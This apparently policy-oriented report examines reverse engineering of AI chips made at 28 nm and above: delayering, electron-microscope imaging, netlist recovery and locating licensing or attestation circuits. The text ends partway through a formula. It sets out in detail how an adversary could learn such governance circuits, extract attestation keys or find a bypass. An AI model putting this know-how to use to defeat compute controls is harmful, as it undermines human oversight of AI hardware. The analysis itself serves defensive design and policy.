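# Reverse engineering of AI chips made on mature process nodes, and how long a licensing or attestation circuit can stay secret

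## What a governance circuit is and what reverse engineering could reveal

Reverse engineering a chip means recovering its design from the finished product. An analyst opens the package, removes the chip's layers one at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope, and reconstructs a circuit diagram from the images. Companies do this to look for patent infringement and study competitors, and governments do it to check untrusted parts or copy parts they cannot buy.

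Reverse engineering matters for AI policy because several proposals would build rules about the use of AI chips into the chips themselves. A governance circuit is the part of an AI chip that enforces such a rule or reports on compliance with it, for example by checking that the owner holds a valid licence. Anyone who wants to evade the rule has physical access to the chip and can study it for as long as they like. Their first step may well be to find out how the circuit works. How quickly they can do that, and how much it helps them, depends partly on how the chip is built and partly on where the circuit stores its cryptographic keys.

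### How a factory builds a chip

Engineers design a digital chip by writing code that describes what the circuit should do. Software turns this code into a netlist, a list of the chip's gates and the connections between them. Another program places the gates, routes the wires, and writes a layout file, usually in GDSII format, with a geometric drawing of every layer. The factory uses masks made from that drawing to print the pattern onto a silicon wafer, one layer at a time. It then saws the wafer into dies, and each die goes into a package.

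The transistors at the bottom are switches. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. Designers mostly work with standard cells rather than drawing each transistor. These are small ready-made circuits, such as a logic gate or a flip-flop, which stores one bit. A two-input NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1, takes four transistors, and a flip-flop takes about twenty. A cell library holds hundreds of types or more, and a large chip repeats them many millions of times, but an analyst has to work out each type only once.

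The metal wiring sits above the cells in a stack of layers, often eight to ten at 28 nm. Insulator separates the layers, and small vertical plugs (vias) connect them. The lowest wires connect transistors within a cell, higher ones connect cells to each other, and the thick wires at the top carry power and long-distance signals.

The netlist is physically present in the die, as cells in the silicon and connections in the metal, and reverse engineering recovers it by working backwards through the design process. The software discarded the engineers' signal names and comments when it produced the netlist, so the analyst gets a very large, unlabelled diagram. The diagram also excludes firmware stored in rewritable memory.

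Fixed data may or may not be part of the chip's layout, depending on the type of memory that stores it. Mask ROM is memory whose contents are part of the layout and identical on every copy, so a good enough set of images will reveal them. An antifuse is a memory element that the manufacturer can program once, after fabrication, often to store a key unique to one chip. The layout file shows where the antifuses are but not what they hold.

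### Process nodes and the 28 nm line

A process node is the label for a generation of chip manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean smaller, denser transistors. The number once matched a physical dimension but no longer does. At the 28 nm node, the finest wires repeat roughly every 90 nm, and at the 5 nm node, roughly every 30 nm.

NVIDIA's GM200, its largest 28 nm processor, has 8 billion transistors on about 600 square millimetres. Its H100, made on a 5 nm-class process, has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres. At the GM200's density, the H100's transistors would cover about 6,000 square millimetres. Ordinary lithography machines cannot print a die much larger than 860 square millimetres, so those transistors would need at least seven dies of that size.

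"Mature" usually means 28 nm or older, because several things changed just below that node. Transistors at 28 nm are flat (planar). At 16 and 14 nm, the big contract manufacturers switched to fins, thin ridges of silicon with the gate wrapped over them. Intel had switched earlier, at 22 nm. There was a planar 20 nm generation in between, but its finest layers had to be printed in two passes, which raised the cost, and many customers stayed at 28 nm. US law follows roughly the same boundary. The CHIPS Act of 2022 treats logic chips of the 28 nm generation or older as "legacy", while the export controls of October 2022 start at 16/14 nm and at non-planar transistors.

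From here on, "mature" means 28 nm and above. Some sources also include 14 nm, which factories have run for more than a decade. This report excludes it because its transistors are fin-shaped and its features are smaller, so reverse engineering results from a 28 nm chip may not apply to it.

### Licensing and attestation

Both kinds of governance circuit rely on public-key cryptography. One party generates two mathematically related numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares with everyone. It uses the private key to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but the public key doesn't let them sign new messages. For the schemes in common use today, nobody has published a practical way to work out the private key from the public key.

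A licensing circuit lets the chip work only while it holds a valid, signed permission. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this offline licensing. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early policy study from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares the permission, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew at intervals, to the keys that unlock proprietary software.

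Suppose a regulator holds a private key and every chip contains the matching public key. When a licence is about to expire, the circuit generates a nonce, a random number used once, and sends it out with the chip's serial number. The regulator confirms that the approved owner still has the chip, then signs a short message containing the serial number, the nonce and a term of, say, thirty days. If the signature is valid and the nonce is the one the circuit just generated, the circuit leaves the arithmetic units on for another thirty days. Without the nonce, the owner could record one valid licence and send it back to the chip every month indefinitely.

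An attestation circuit uses a private key stored in the chip to sign statements about the chip's identity, software, use or location. Suppose a bank rents a GPU and wants proof that nobody has tampered with its firmware. The bank sends a nonce, a number used only once, so it can tell a new response from a replayed one. The circuit computes a short digital fingerprint of the firmware, signs the fingerprint and the nonce together, and returns the result. The bank checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has vouched for, and compares the fingerprint with the one the manufacturer lists for the genuine firmware.

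A licensing circuit of this kind need not contain any secret that can sign a licence. The regulator keeps the signing key, so an analyst who recovered every gate and every stored bit would still be unable to issue a licence. The circuit does have to protect its public key from replacement, and its nonces have to be unpredictable. An attestation circuit, by contrast, must hold a secret key because it signs statements itself, and anyone who extracts that key can sign false statements in the chip's name.

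### Where law and products stood in early December 2026

The Chip Security Act is the US bill that comes closest to requiring anything like this, but it is not yet law. The May 2025 Senate text would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on chips covered by the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then rewrote the House version and approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*.

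The rewritten text is much looser. The deadline is now one year, and Commerce would choose the required mechanism, which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, such as periodic audits at the customer's site. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, quotes the relevant passages. A version offered in June for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, begins with an official assessment of which mechanisms might work.

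Passage now looks more likely. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act and two other chip-export bills to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. An advocate interviewed the same day for Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) was more guarded, and saw at most a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending measures would pass.

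Even if the act passes, it will not require a licensing circuit. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that rules out interpreting it as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, had wanted to go further. Reuters reported that he planned a bill that would also require full licensing, by stopping chips from booting without a proper export licence.

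Accounts differ on whether the industry can deliver even the tracking part. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade body, called the act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says NVIDIA, a member of that association, told him privately that it could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account and adds that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

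In December 2025 NVIDIA announced an optional monitoring service for data centres and stated that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, is generally available. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (GPU rental firms) outside the United States to run the software. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) adds that NVIDIA gave no start date.

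NVIDIA runs the service's attestation check daily or on demand. A program on the host machine requests measurements of the GPU's configuration, and the GPU signs them with a key that traces back to NVIDIA. A remote service then compares the signed values with reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the firmware. NVIDIA supports the check only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, gets the monitoring without the attestation.

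The software estimates location from the time a machine takes to communicate with NVIDIA's servers, according to the trade publication TechInformed. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives two milliseconds after the request was sent came from no more than about 200 km away. Delays and detours in real networks make the estimate less precise. Voltgrid News cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, for an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, while the Center for AI Safety gives about 50 miles. Either is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China. Timing locates only the machine that replies, so the scheme also needs the signature to show that the reply came from the right chip. The scheme is therefore no more secure than the chip's private key.

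NVIDIA publishes the source code of the host program so that customers can audit it, so an adversary can already read it without opening a chip. The adversary would need to reverse engineer only the small piece of silicon that protects the key and signs.

Dedicated licensing circuits on AI chips are much further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 proposed mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative. The mechanisms that international treaties would most need, including enforcement built into hardware, were among the least mature. The proposed circuits are small, though. In James Petrie's embedded off-switch design, each licence-checking block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, equivalent to 10,000 NAND gates.

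### AI chips at 28 nm and above

Some AI chips are made on mature nodes. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, which went into its data centres in 2015, was a 28 nm chip, as were IBM's TrueNorth and Tsinghua University's Tianjic, two research chips modelled loosely on neurons. Among commercial products, BrainChip's AKD1000 and the Journey 2 driver-assistance processor from the Chinese firm Horizon Robotics use 28 nm, and Mythic's M1076 uses 40 nm.

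The Mythic chip uses compute-in-memory, a family of designs that do arithmetic inside the memory array to reduce the energy used to move data back and forth. Much of this research happens at 28 nm or nearby nodes, and Chinese university groups presented several 28 nm designs in 2025 at ISSCC, the field's main circuits conference. Part of the attraction is surely that Chinese factories can make 28 nm chips in volume without the equipment that export controls restrict.

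Chips made on mature nodes provide a very small share of AI computing. Google's 2015 chip could do 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, while an H100 does nearly 2,000 trillion, so one H100 can replace more than twenty of them. NVIDIA moved its data-centre GPUs off 28 nm in 2016, and Huawei's Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative, are 7 nm-class parts. Public estimates of AI computing rarely break it down by node, but mature chips probably do very little of the training of large models. They are used mainly in cameras, cars, earphones and factory sensors, which nobody proposes to license.

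Reverse engineering of mature-node chips can still matter for advanced AI chips, because the governance circuit need not be on the same die as the circuits that do the arithmetic. One of the architectures that Ansari describes puts enforcement in a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure, between the AI chip and the outside world. The designer would not have to make that processor at 4 nm. Security chips like those in bank cards are mostly made on mature nodes, partly because the flash memory they rely on is hard to shrink below 28 nm. A 4 nm accelerator could therefore depend for its licence on a 40 nm chip, which an adversary would naturally target first.

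Countries cut off from advanced factories may also rely on large numbers of older chips, and an agreement with such a country would have to cover them. This is more speculative, since Huawei already has 7 nm chips.

### What an adversary may want

"Breaking" a governance circuit can mean any of four things.

1. Learning the design: recovering the netlist and understanding how the circuit decides.
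2. Reading secrets stored in one chip, above all a private key.
3. Altering a chip so that the circuit no longer binds it.
4. Making a copy of the chip, or a version of it without the circuit.

Imaging is a direct way to learn a chip's design. It destroys a few chips but has to succeed only once, because every copy has the same layout. It also reveals the contents of mask ROM, which is harmless if the ROM holds a public key but disastrous if it holds a shared private key.

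Reverse engineering the chip's design does not reveal keys written after manufacture. An attacker has to measure the particular chip that holds the key, and must repeat the work for each chip if every chip has its own key. What the attacker gains also depends on the circuit. A stolen attestation key lets the attacker impersonate one chip, perhaps to report that it is in Singapore when it is not. A licensing circuit of the kind described above does not contain such a key.

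Altering the circuit is hard to do at scale. A diagram may show exactly which wire carries the "licence valid" signal, but someone still has to reach that wire on a working chip without destroying the chip, for instance with a focused ion beam, which can cut and deposit material at very small scale. An owner of 10,000 smuggled accelerators would have to succeed at this 10,000 times. A designer should worry more that the diagram will expose a mistake, some unintended sequence of inputs that makes the circuit accept a bad licence. Exploiting it might require no physical changes, and the same attack would work on every chip of the model.

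Copying the chip requires recovering the design of the entire die, whereas the other aims may need only the part containing the governance circuit. It also requires a factory willing to produce the copy, and China has such factories at 28 nm. A copy without the circuit would escape licensing, though a state with those resources might do better to design its own accelerator. Copying achieves little against attestation because the copy has no key that the manufacturer has vouched for, and a verifier will reject whatever it signs.

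Knowing the design still helps an attacker find the key, work out where to alter the circuit, and search for mistakes in the design. How much easier these attacks become varies enormously with how well the circuit resists them once its design is known.

CNAS warned in 2024 that firms do not usually build the commercial versions of these security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the chip in hand, and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden them. Ansari, who distinguishes commercial, non-state and state adversaries, doubts that absolute tamper-proofing is the right standard and argues for circuits that reliably show evidence of tampering, backed by inspections like those used for nuclear safeguards. An inspector can find a cut wire, but whoever set the rule may never learn that an adversary has the design, because imaging a chip bought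 on the open market leaves no mark on anyone else's chips.

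## From packaged chip to netlist

To learn how a governance circuit works, an adversary starts with several copies of the chip and tries to recover a netlist. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 peer-reviewed publications on hardware reverse engineering, divides the work into five stages: preparing the sample, imaging it, stitching and stacking the images, recognising the wires and cells, and extracting the netlist. Preparation and imaging need a laboratory, while the later stages run on computers, with people checking the results.

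Someone reverse engineering only a licensing circuit can focus on a region of interest, the part of the die that seems to contain it. They still have to remove the layers above that region cleanly, but they have far less to photograph and recognise.

### Sample preparation

Analysts first remove the package. Most packages are plastic, and analysts usually dissolve them. Some have a cover that comes off mechanically, and where several dies share one metal lid, the analyst mills the lid away. This leaves a bare die. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score attacks that involve reverse engineering. It counts a photograph of the bare die as the first of many intermediate results an attacker might use.

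Before removing any layers, analysts often sacrifice one copy of the chip by cutting vertically through it. The cross-section shows each layer's thickness and materials, which analysts use to choose a removal method for each layer. The same measurements reveal the process node. Hepp and colleagues note that an analyst with a database of known manufacturing processes may be able to identify the exact process.

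There are three broad ways to remove a layer. Wet etching uses a liquid that reacts with one material but not others. It works well when the material underneath resists the liquid, but the liquid also etches sideways and can destroy features near the edge of the die. Polishing wears the surface down mechanically, often with chemical help, but corners and edges wear faster than the middle. Dry etching uses gases, plasmas or ion beams and generally gives finer control. Laboratories combine these methods because a chip has thick layers at the top and very thin ones at the bottom.

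The surface has to stay flat whatever the method. On a die 24 mm wide with lower wiring layers about 150 nm thick, a tilt of one part in 160,000 puts one edge 150 nm lower than the other, so that edge shows the next layer down.

The analyst also has to know when to stop removing each layer. Some laboratories check progress under a microscope, while others measure the ultraviolet light that the surface gives off under an ion beam, which changes when the beam reaches a different material. Stopping too early leaves scraps of the layer above. Going too far removes wires that can't be restored, so a bad mistake halfway down means starting again on another copy of the chip.

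### Imaging, stitching and stacking

Analysts image each newly exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and records the electrons that come back. For metal layers, they mostly record electrons that bounce back off the sample's atoms, because metal returns more of them than the insulator around it. For transistor gates, they record slower electrons that the beam knocks out of the surface, because these show fine relief. The operator also chooses the beam's energy and how long it stays on each point, trading image quality against time. Karadağ and colleagues report that the best settings differ between instruments, even for the same layer of the same chip.

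A single speck of dust can hide a connection. Residue from delayering can also degrade the image by worsening the build-up of electric charge under the beam.

One image covers only a tiny part of a layer, so the microscope captures the layer as a grid of overlapping tiles. *Automatic Error Detection in Integrated Circuits Image Segmentation* (2022) used images from commercial microprocessors, flash memories and other chips. Each image was 8,192 pixels square and covered an area about 23 micrometres across. At that size, a block of circuitry measuring 500 by 100 micrometres would need about 110 tiles per layer, even without overlap.

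Stitching software positions each tile by matching the strips where it overlaps its neighbours. It then adjusts all the tiles together so that small errors do not accumulate across the mosaic. To stack the layers, it picks anchor points shared by adjacent layers and warps the images until the points coincide. This produces a three-dimensional model in which each via lines up with the wire it touches.

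Even small misalignments can produce wrong connections. At 28 nm, the 90 nm spacing of the finest wires is 0.4% of the width of one of those tiles. A stitching error of that size connects every fine wire that crosses the seam to the continuation of the wire next to it. The same error between two layers can place vias on the wrong wires. Memory arrays are especially hard to stitch because their contents repeat, so a wrong position can match as well as the right one.

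### Recognition and netlist extraction

In the fourth stage, called semantic segmentation, software marks which pixels in the image stack belong to wires, vias and transistors. Analysts once did this by hand, at first by crawling over large printed images. Early software for metal layers separated bright pixels from dark ones, and later versions also used design rules, such as how wide a wire should be. Most recent research uses neural networks trained on images in which a person has marked the wires.

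The standard cells at the bottom require a different technique, usually template matching. The analyst works out what a NAND cell looks like, for example, and software finds every other place on the die with the same pattern. If the cell library is unknown, the analyst first has to build one, either by hand or with software that looks for repeated shapes. Instead of matching templates, the analyst can recognise individual transistors and deduce each gate from how they connect.

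The standard mistakes at this stage are showing a break in an intact wire (a false open), joining two separate wires (a false short), missing a via, and marking a via where none exists. A wire drawn slightly too thick does no harm if it touches nothing else, so the more useful error measures count only mistakes that change the circuit.

To extract the netlist, software follows each connection from a cell up through the vias and wires and down to the next cell. The result is a "flat" netlist, a single list with no division into functional blocks, and working out what it does is a separate step. Some earlier mistakes show up here. A gate input connected to nothing suggests a false open, and two gate outputs joined together usually mean a false short. Karadağ and colleagues suggest that correcting some errors at this stage may take less work than going back to the images, and call for research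 into which ones.

### Why errors carry forward

Recognition software is mostly designed for clean images, but no laboratory can produce completely clean ones. An error in sample preparation therefore tends to appear two or three stages later as a wrong connection in the netlist.

*SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of damage from chip preparation. The paper adapts Meta's Segment Anything Model 2, a general-purpose model that outlines objects in photographs, to outline metal wires in SEM images. The images came from 48 metal layers of 14 chips, with feature sizes from around 200 nm down to 20 nm. In the images with the most errors, preparation had accidentally removed some vias, and the software then mishandled the narrow wires around the holes. Elsewhere, delayering had stripped wires away and left only their outlines.

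An adversary needs several copies of the chip. The cross-section uses up one, a failed delayering uses up another, and some layers may be easier to reach from the back of the die, which takes a further copy. Since every copy has the same layout, the adversary can use the best image of each layer from any of them. For a chip on open sale, getting a few extra copies is a minor obstacle. It would be harder if the governance circuit were in a product that its maker supplied only to a few known customers.

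### Why recognition transfers badly between chips

Gehrmann and colleagues trained their model on seven of the 14 chips. On new images from those seven, it made 263 errors in 36,413 wires, a rate of 0.72%. On the other seven chips, the rate was 5.53%. Older methods did much worse. The error rate of U-Net, a widely used image-segmentation network, rose from 4.44% on chips it had been trained on to 44.9% on the others, where most of its errors were detections of wires that did not exist.

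A network trained to recognise copper in one set of images may fail on another set from a chip of the same generation, for two main reasons. Chips from different factories and nodes contain different materials and shapes, and each laboratory's sample preparation and microscope settings change the brightness, contrast and noise. The most common error made by Gehrmann and colleagues' model also changed, from false shorts on familiar chips (more than half of errors) to false opens on unfamiliar ones (nearly two-thirds). The unfamiliar images were also of lower quality, so the gap between the two groups probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity.

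Petrie's licence-checking block, one example of a governance circuit, has 10,000 NAND gates. If each gate accounts for three separate pieces of wire, an assumption made only for illustration, the block contains 30,000 pieces. An error rate of 5.53% would give about 1,660 mistakes, and 0.72% would give about 220. Nobody can reliably read a circuit with 1,660 wrong connections, but a small team could find and correct them.

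An adversary can also reduce the number by marking the wires in a sample of images from the target chip and training on those. Poor transfer therefore adds some labour for each new chip model, not for each copy. It is a much bigger problem for an inspector who checks many different chips than for an adversary who cares about one. Gehrmann and colleagues have published their trained model, which can run on consumer hardware, so a newcomer no longer has to start from nothing. They also found that accuracy on unfamiliar chips kept improving as they added chips to the training set, with no sign of levelling off.

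Recognition still involves manual correction, which Karadağ and colleagues call unavoidable in practice. They consider fully automatic recognition unrealistic. Sometimes the image lacks the necessary information. The people who prepared the reference data for Gehrmann and colleagues could not always decide whether two wires touched.

Software can at least show reviewers where to look. The error detector in *Automatic Error Detection in Integrated Circuits Image Segmentation* flagged 92% of the image patches that contained wire errors, and 93% of its flags were correct. For vias, it found 96% of the errors, and 90% of its flags were correct. A reviewer who checked only the flagged patches would have much less work, but would miss about one in twelve of the patches with wire errors. The via detector also assumes that the wires are already correct, so wire errors missed in the previous step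 can cause it to make mistakes. In one low-contrast image, it made 956 wrong detections, most of them false alarms.

### A worked case at 45 nm

*A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering a 45 nm Node* (Patel, Baur and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed public account of delayering at a mature node. It describes how a US team took apart one module of a 45 nm chip, after an earlier project on a 130 nm chip. Six of the team's members worked at Battelle, a research contractor, and two at the Air Force Research Laboratory, which sponsored the project. The team did the work for defensive reasons, to check that an overseas factory had built what the designer ordered.

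The module was a serial peripheral interface, a simple block that lets a chip exchange data with other components. It measured about 500 by 100 micrometres. It had 24 layers: 11 of metal, 10 of vias between them, and three at the bottom for the transistors and their contacts. The top metal layer was more than 2,200 nm thick, with no feature smaller than 4,000 nm. The four lowest metal layers were 136 to 175 nm thick, with features as small as 70 nm. The transistor gates measured 40 nm.

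The team removed the upper layers by polishing. The factory had left the top metal layer uneven, so the team first flattened it with a hard, flat abrasive. A softer pad would have followed the bumps and left every layer below uneven too. The team then polished down to the fifth metal layer with finer particles.

Below that, the particles were a problem because, at 50 nm across, they were nearly as large as the features and could block or destroy them. The copper also smeared, bridging wires that should have been separate, and recognition software interprets such bridges as short circuits. The team reduced the smearing by changing to a polishing fluid made for copper. For most of the via layers, they dissolved the copper and photographed the empty holes.

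This approach failed on the lowest via layer, which was so thin that the holes hardly stood out in the image and the tungsten contacts underneath showed through. The team therefore worked from the back of the die. They thinned the silicon, etched away the rest, and used an ion beam to remove the remaining material about 50 nm at a time, checking under the microscope after each step. They reached the transistor layers in the same way.

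By 2021, a specialist team had reconstructed the whole module from the shapes recovered from each layer. The same physical work is therefore clearly possible for a governance circuit of similar size at 45 nm.

An adversary would have had a somewhat harder task, though. The chip was built on a buried layer of glass, which stopped the etching from the back before it reached the transistors. Most ordinary chips, including most 28 nm processors, have no such layer. The team also knew where the module was, and they skipped one layer of vias because the layout contained nothing there within the module, which suggests that they had the design file. The article is about preparation, and it neither reports how many errors the recovered shapes contained nor takes the module as far as a working netlist.

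### Faster delayering

Ion beams are precise but slow, and several groups have tried to speed up the work or extend it to a whole die. A patent from Sandia National Laboratories, *Plasma-based method for delayering of circuits*, covers exposing an entire die or wafer to plasma while detecting when each metal layer appears. One version uses a plasma that removes all the materials in a layer at about the same rate, and another alternates between two plasmas that remove different materials.

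DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025), in *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, used a broad ion beam to remove layers from a chip far more advanced than any this report calls mature. They worked from the back, where the thinnest layers come first, and added a vapour so that the beam removed metal and insulator at similar rates. They used ultraviolet light from the surface to tell when to stop. The method removed layers evenly across almost the full chip, but the beam worked more slowly on certain charge-storing structures and left remnants of the layer above there.

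The images from that project's multi-beam microscope were clear enough for a person to pick out individual wires and vias. But on one metal layer the contrast varied along the wires, which made extraction with conventional algorithms "difficult if not impossible". Early attempts with AI methods looked much more promising. Even at 10 nm, extracting the wiring from the images was also hard, perhaps harder than removing the layers.

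The other method uses a laser. In *Rapid Chip Reverse Engineering Using Laser, FIB, and SEM* (2024), Maniscalco, Choi and colleagues cut down almost to the layer of interest with extremely short laser pulses, which heat the surroundings very little, then polished the last part with a focused ion beam. They call the laser "orders of magnitude faster" than an ion beam alone, though their two-page report gives no times. It shows a staircase cut to different depths in a test chip and a buried metal layer that the laser exposed without any polishing, but not a complete set of layers from one circuit.

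In a related project, Mohammadi Anaei, May and colleagues (2026) also used the laser for bulk removal and kept the ion beam for brief finishing work (*Correlative Laser–FIB/SEM Workflows for Metrology, Inspection, and Characterization of Advanced Microelectronics Packaging*). They report damage extending less than about 150 nm from the edge of a laser cut. That distance was measured sideways, not downwards, but the lower metal layers in the 45 nm module were about that thick. A laser that damaged the same distance downwards would ruin the next layer, so a gentler method has to remove the last of the material.

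Tescan, a Czech microscope maker whose staff worked on that project, announced a commercial version of the laser equipment in November 2025 (Tescan, 2025). For mature chips, the laser may improve consistency more than speed. Polishing already works for most of the layers, but Maniscalco and colleagues point out that the result depends heavily on the operator's skill. An automated laser would let a less experienced laboratory open packages and strip the thick upper layers while ruining fewer copies.

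X-rays could in principle avoid some of the delayering. In a 2020 tutorial, *Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering*, Botero, Wilson and colleagues describe X-ray methods that image a chip without destroying it, and expect them to save time on the upper metal layers. Imaging the small features near the transistors would still require an electron microscope.

### Is 28 nm and above routine?

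People who work on chip security often describe reverse engineering at 28 nm and above as routine, and the public record partly supports them. Of the publications that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed, 87 cover non-reconfigurable chips. Forty of these state a process node, mostly between 180 and 28 nm, generations that the industry introduced from 1999 to 2010. Only four cover FinFETs, and none covers the newest generation, gate-all-around transistors, which reached production around 2022.

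Public researchers have worked repeatedly at mature nodes and done very little at smaller ones. Many of the papers improve a single stage, so the work doesn't amount to some 36 recovered netlists. Gehrmann and colleagues observe that earlier work on recognising wires often used images from one layer of one chip. Little of the research is easy to check. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 publications they examined, mostly because so few came with usable code and data.

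Another 39 papers do not disclose the node. If even a quarter of them concerned chips with fins, the number of such papers would more than triple. Researchers commonly withhold such details for legal reasons. Gehrmann and colleagues could not identify most of their chips or publish most of their images, and cite copyright, licence terms and the risk of being sued. The survey also excluded everything not written in English, so it omits what Chinese laboratories have published in Chinese, which is a serious gap when assessing a circuit meant to enforce rules on chips in China.

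Some evidence suggests that reverse engineering chips made on mature nodes is not routine. Lippmann, Baehr and colleagues (2025) describe RESEC, a project whose participants include the German chipmaker Infineon, the Fraunhofer research institutes and the Technical University of Munich. It mainly aimed to develop, verify and optimise a complete reverse engineering process for nodes of 40 nm and below. These organisations are well equipped, yet they still treated the full process as a research problem. That range includes chips with fins, however, so the difficulty may have been mostly with the smaller nodes.

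Commercial and state laboratories matter most here, but the published record covers them least. Commercial firms sell this work to clients who want it kept confidential, and state laboratories have their own reasons for secrecy. Of the papers with defence funding or affiliations, 10% released code or data, compared with 7% of those with industry affiliations and 19% of the rest. *Integrated Circuit Testing Facility*, a web page from the Pentagon's Defense Microelectronics Activity archived in 2016, is unusually direct. It says that when a chip has no documentation, the laboratory takes it apart to learn enough "so that we can reproduce it", but it does not specify the nodes. The 10 nm work by DiBattista and colleagues drew heavily on a project funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, so at least one government was paying for work well beyond mature nodes.

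Extracting a netlist at these nodes is routine in the sense that specialists know how to do each step and have done so repeatedly, but the process is not automated from end to end. A designer should assume that a competent laboratory with several copies of a chip can recover a small block at 28 nm or above. The shortage of papers on smaller nodes is weak evidence that a state could not do the same there, because the organisations most likely to have succeeded are the least likely to publish.

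## Finding and understanding the governance circuit

An adversary who has extracted a flat, unlabelled netlist, often called a "sea of gates", still has to find the governance circuit in it and work out what the circuit does. Karadağ and colleagues divide this work into four steps. The analyst splits the netlist into groups of gates (partitioning), works out what each group does (module identification), combines the groups into a procedure (algorithmic recovery), and interprets that procedure in context. Real projects move back and forth between these steps. Hepp and colleagues describe the work as exploratory because so much depends on the target.

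A small invented example will help. Suppose a licensing circuit contains a signature-checking block with four main parts:

- a random number generator, which produces the nonce
- a multiplier, which does the arithmetic for checking a signature
- a comparator, which tests whether the result equals the value that a genuine signature would give
- a usage counter, which starts at the licensed amount after each successful check and counts down to zero.

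A state machine, a circuit that steps through a fixed set of stages, controls when each part operates. Many signature schemes use elliptic curves, which allow fairly short keys, and work with numbers about 256 bits long. To save space, this block has only a 16-bit multiplier, so it handles each long number in 16 pieces. It would need roughly 4,000 cells, more than 1,000 of them flip-flops.

### Locating the block

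The adversary must first choose a region of interest. *Practical Partial Hardware Reverse Engineering Analysis* (Courbon, 2019) describes a cheap way to narrow the search. The target was a 45 nm chip measuring 9.3 by 10.4 mm, with several million cells. Courbon removed all the wiring in one step, leaving only the treated areas of silicon that had formed the two ends of each transistor. Preparation took less than 40 minutes and cost a few dollars per chip. An electron microscope then took about 4,500 images in 8.5 hours, unattended. Software found the repeated shapes and recorded the width, position and number of each.

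A flip-flop is much wider than a NAND gate, so a bank of registers shows up as a patch of wide, identical shapes. The invented block would be one such patch, but parts of every ordinary processor on the die would look the same, and an AI chip would probably have many candidates. The method also doesn't show how the cells are connected, and an analyst can only guess at each cell's function because the wires that determine it are gone. But it uses up only one chip, and the adversary can then limit the slow layer-by-layer work to a few places.

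Once the wiring is available, an analyst can start from a recognisable component and follow the wires. Thomas and Nedospasov did this in *On the Impact of Automating the IC Analysis Process* (2015), on a secure microcontroller that they say had gone undefeated for over ten years. They started at the flash memory, whose 16 outputs are easy to see along its edge. They followed one output through three sets of multiplexers, switches that select one of several inputs, to the registers that hold the processor's current instruction. Multiplexers that handle the same word share control signals, so finding one led them to the others. Someone looking for a licensing circuit could start from the memory that holds the chip's serial number.

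### Grouping the gates

Gates in one module usually connect more to each other than to gates elsewhere, and clustering software uses this to find likely module boundaries. Position also helps, because design software places related cells close together to keep the wires short, and an analyst who worked from images knows where every cell is.

An analyst can find smaller groups by looking for bits that belong to the same number, since these normally go through the same operation at the same time. In the invented block, the 256 flip-flops of a long register share the signal that makes them load a new value, and each is fed by a similar arrangement of gates. Grouping flip-flops by these similarities would produce several 256-bit registers, a 32-bit group that turns out to be the usage counter, and some flip-flops that fit no group.

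Many random number generators use ring oscillators, which are loops containing an odd number of inverters. The loop's output never settles, and electrical noise makes its timing drift unpredictably. Designers normally avoid loops without a flip-flop, so a search for them should find this kind of generator quickly. If the analyst found only a shift register with feedback, the licensing scheme would have a serious weakness, because the register produces a predictable sequence.

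### Identifying the arithmetic

A simple 16-bit multiplier has 256 AND gates, one for each pair of input bits, and about 240 small adders that sum their outputs. Software can compare a group of gates with a library of such patterns. But design software often rearranges the gates so thoroughly that no pattern fits, so many tools instead test what the group computes.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTLREX*, simulate the gates and fit a formula to the results. For an output w bits wide, the formula is

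y = (c₀ + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + …) mod 2^w

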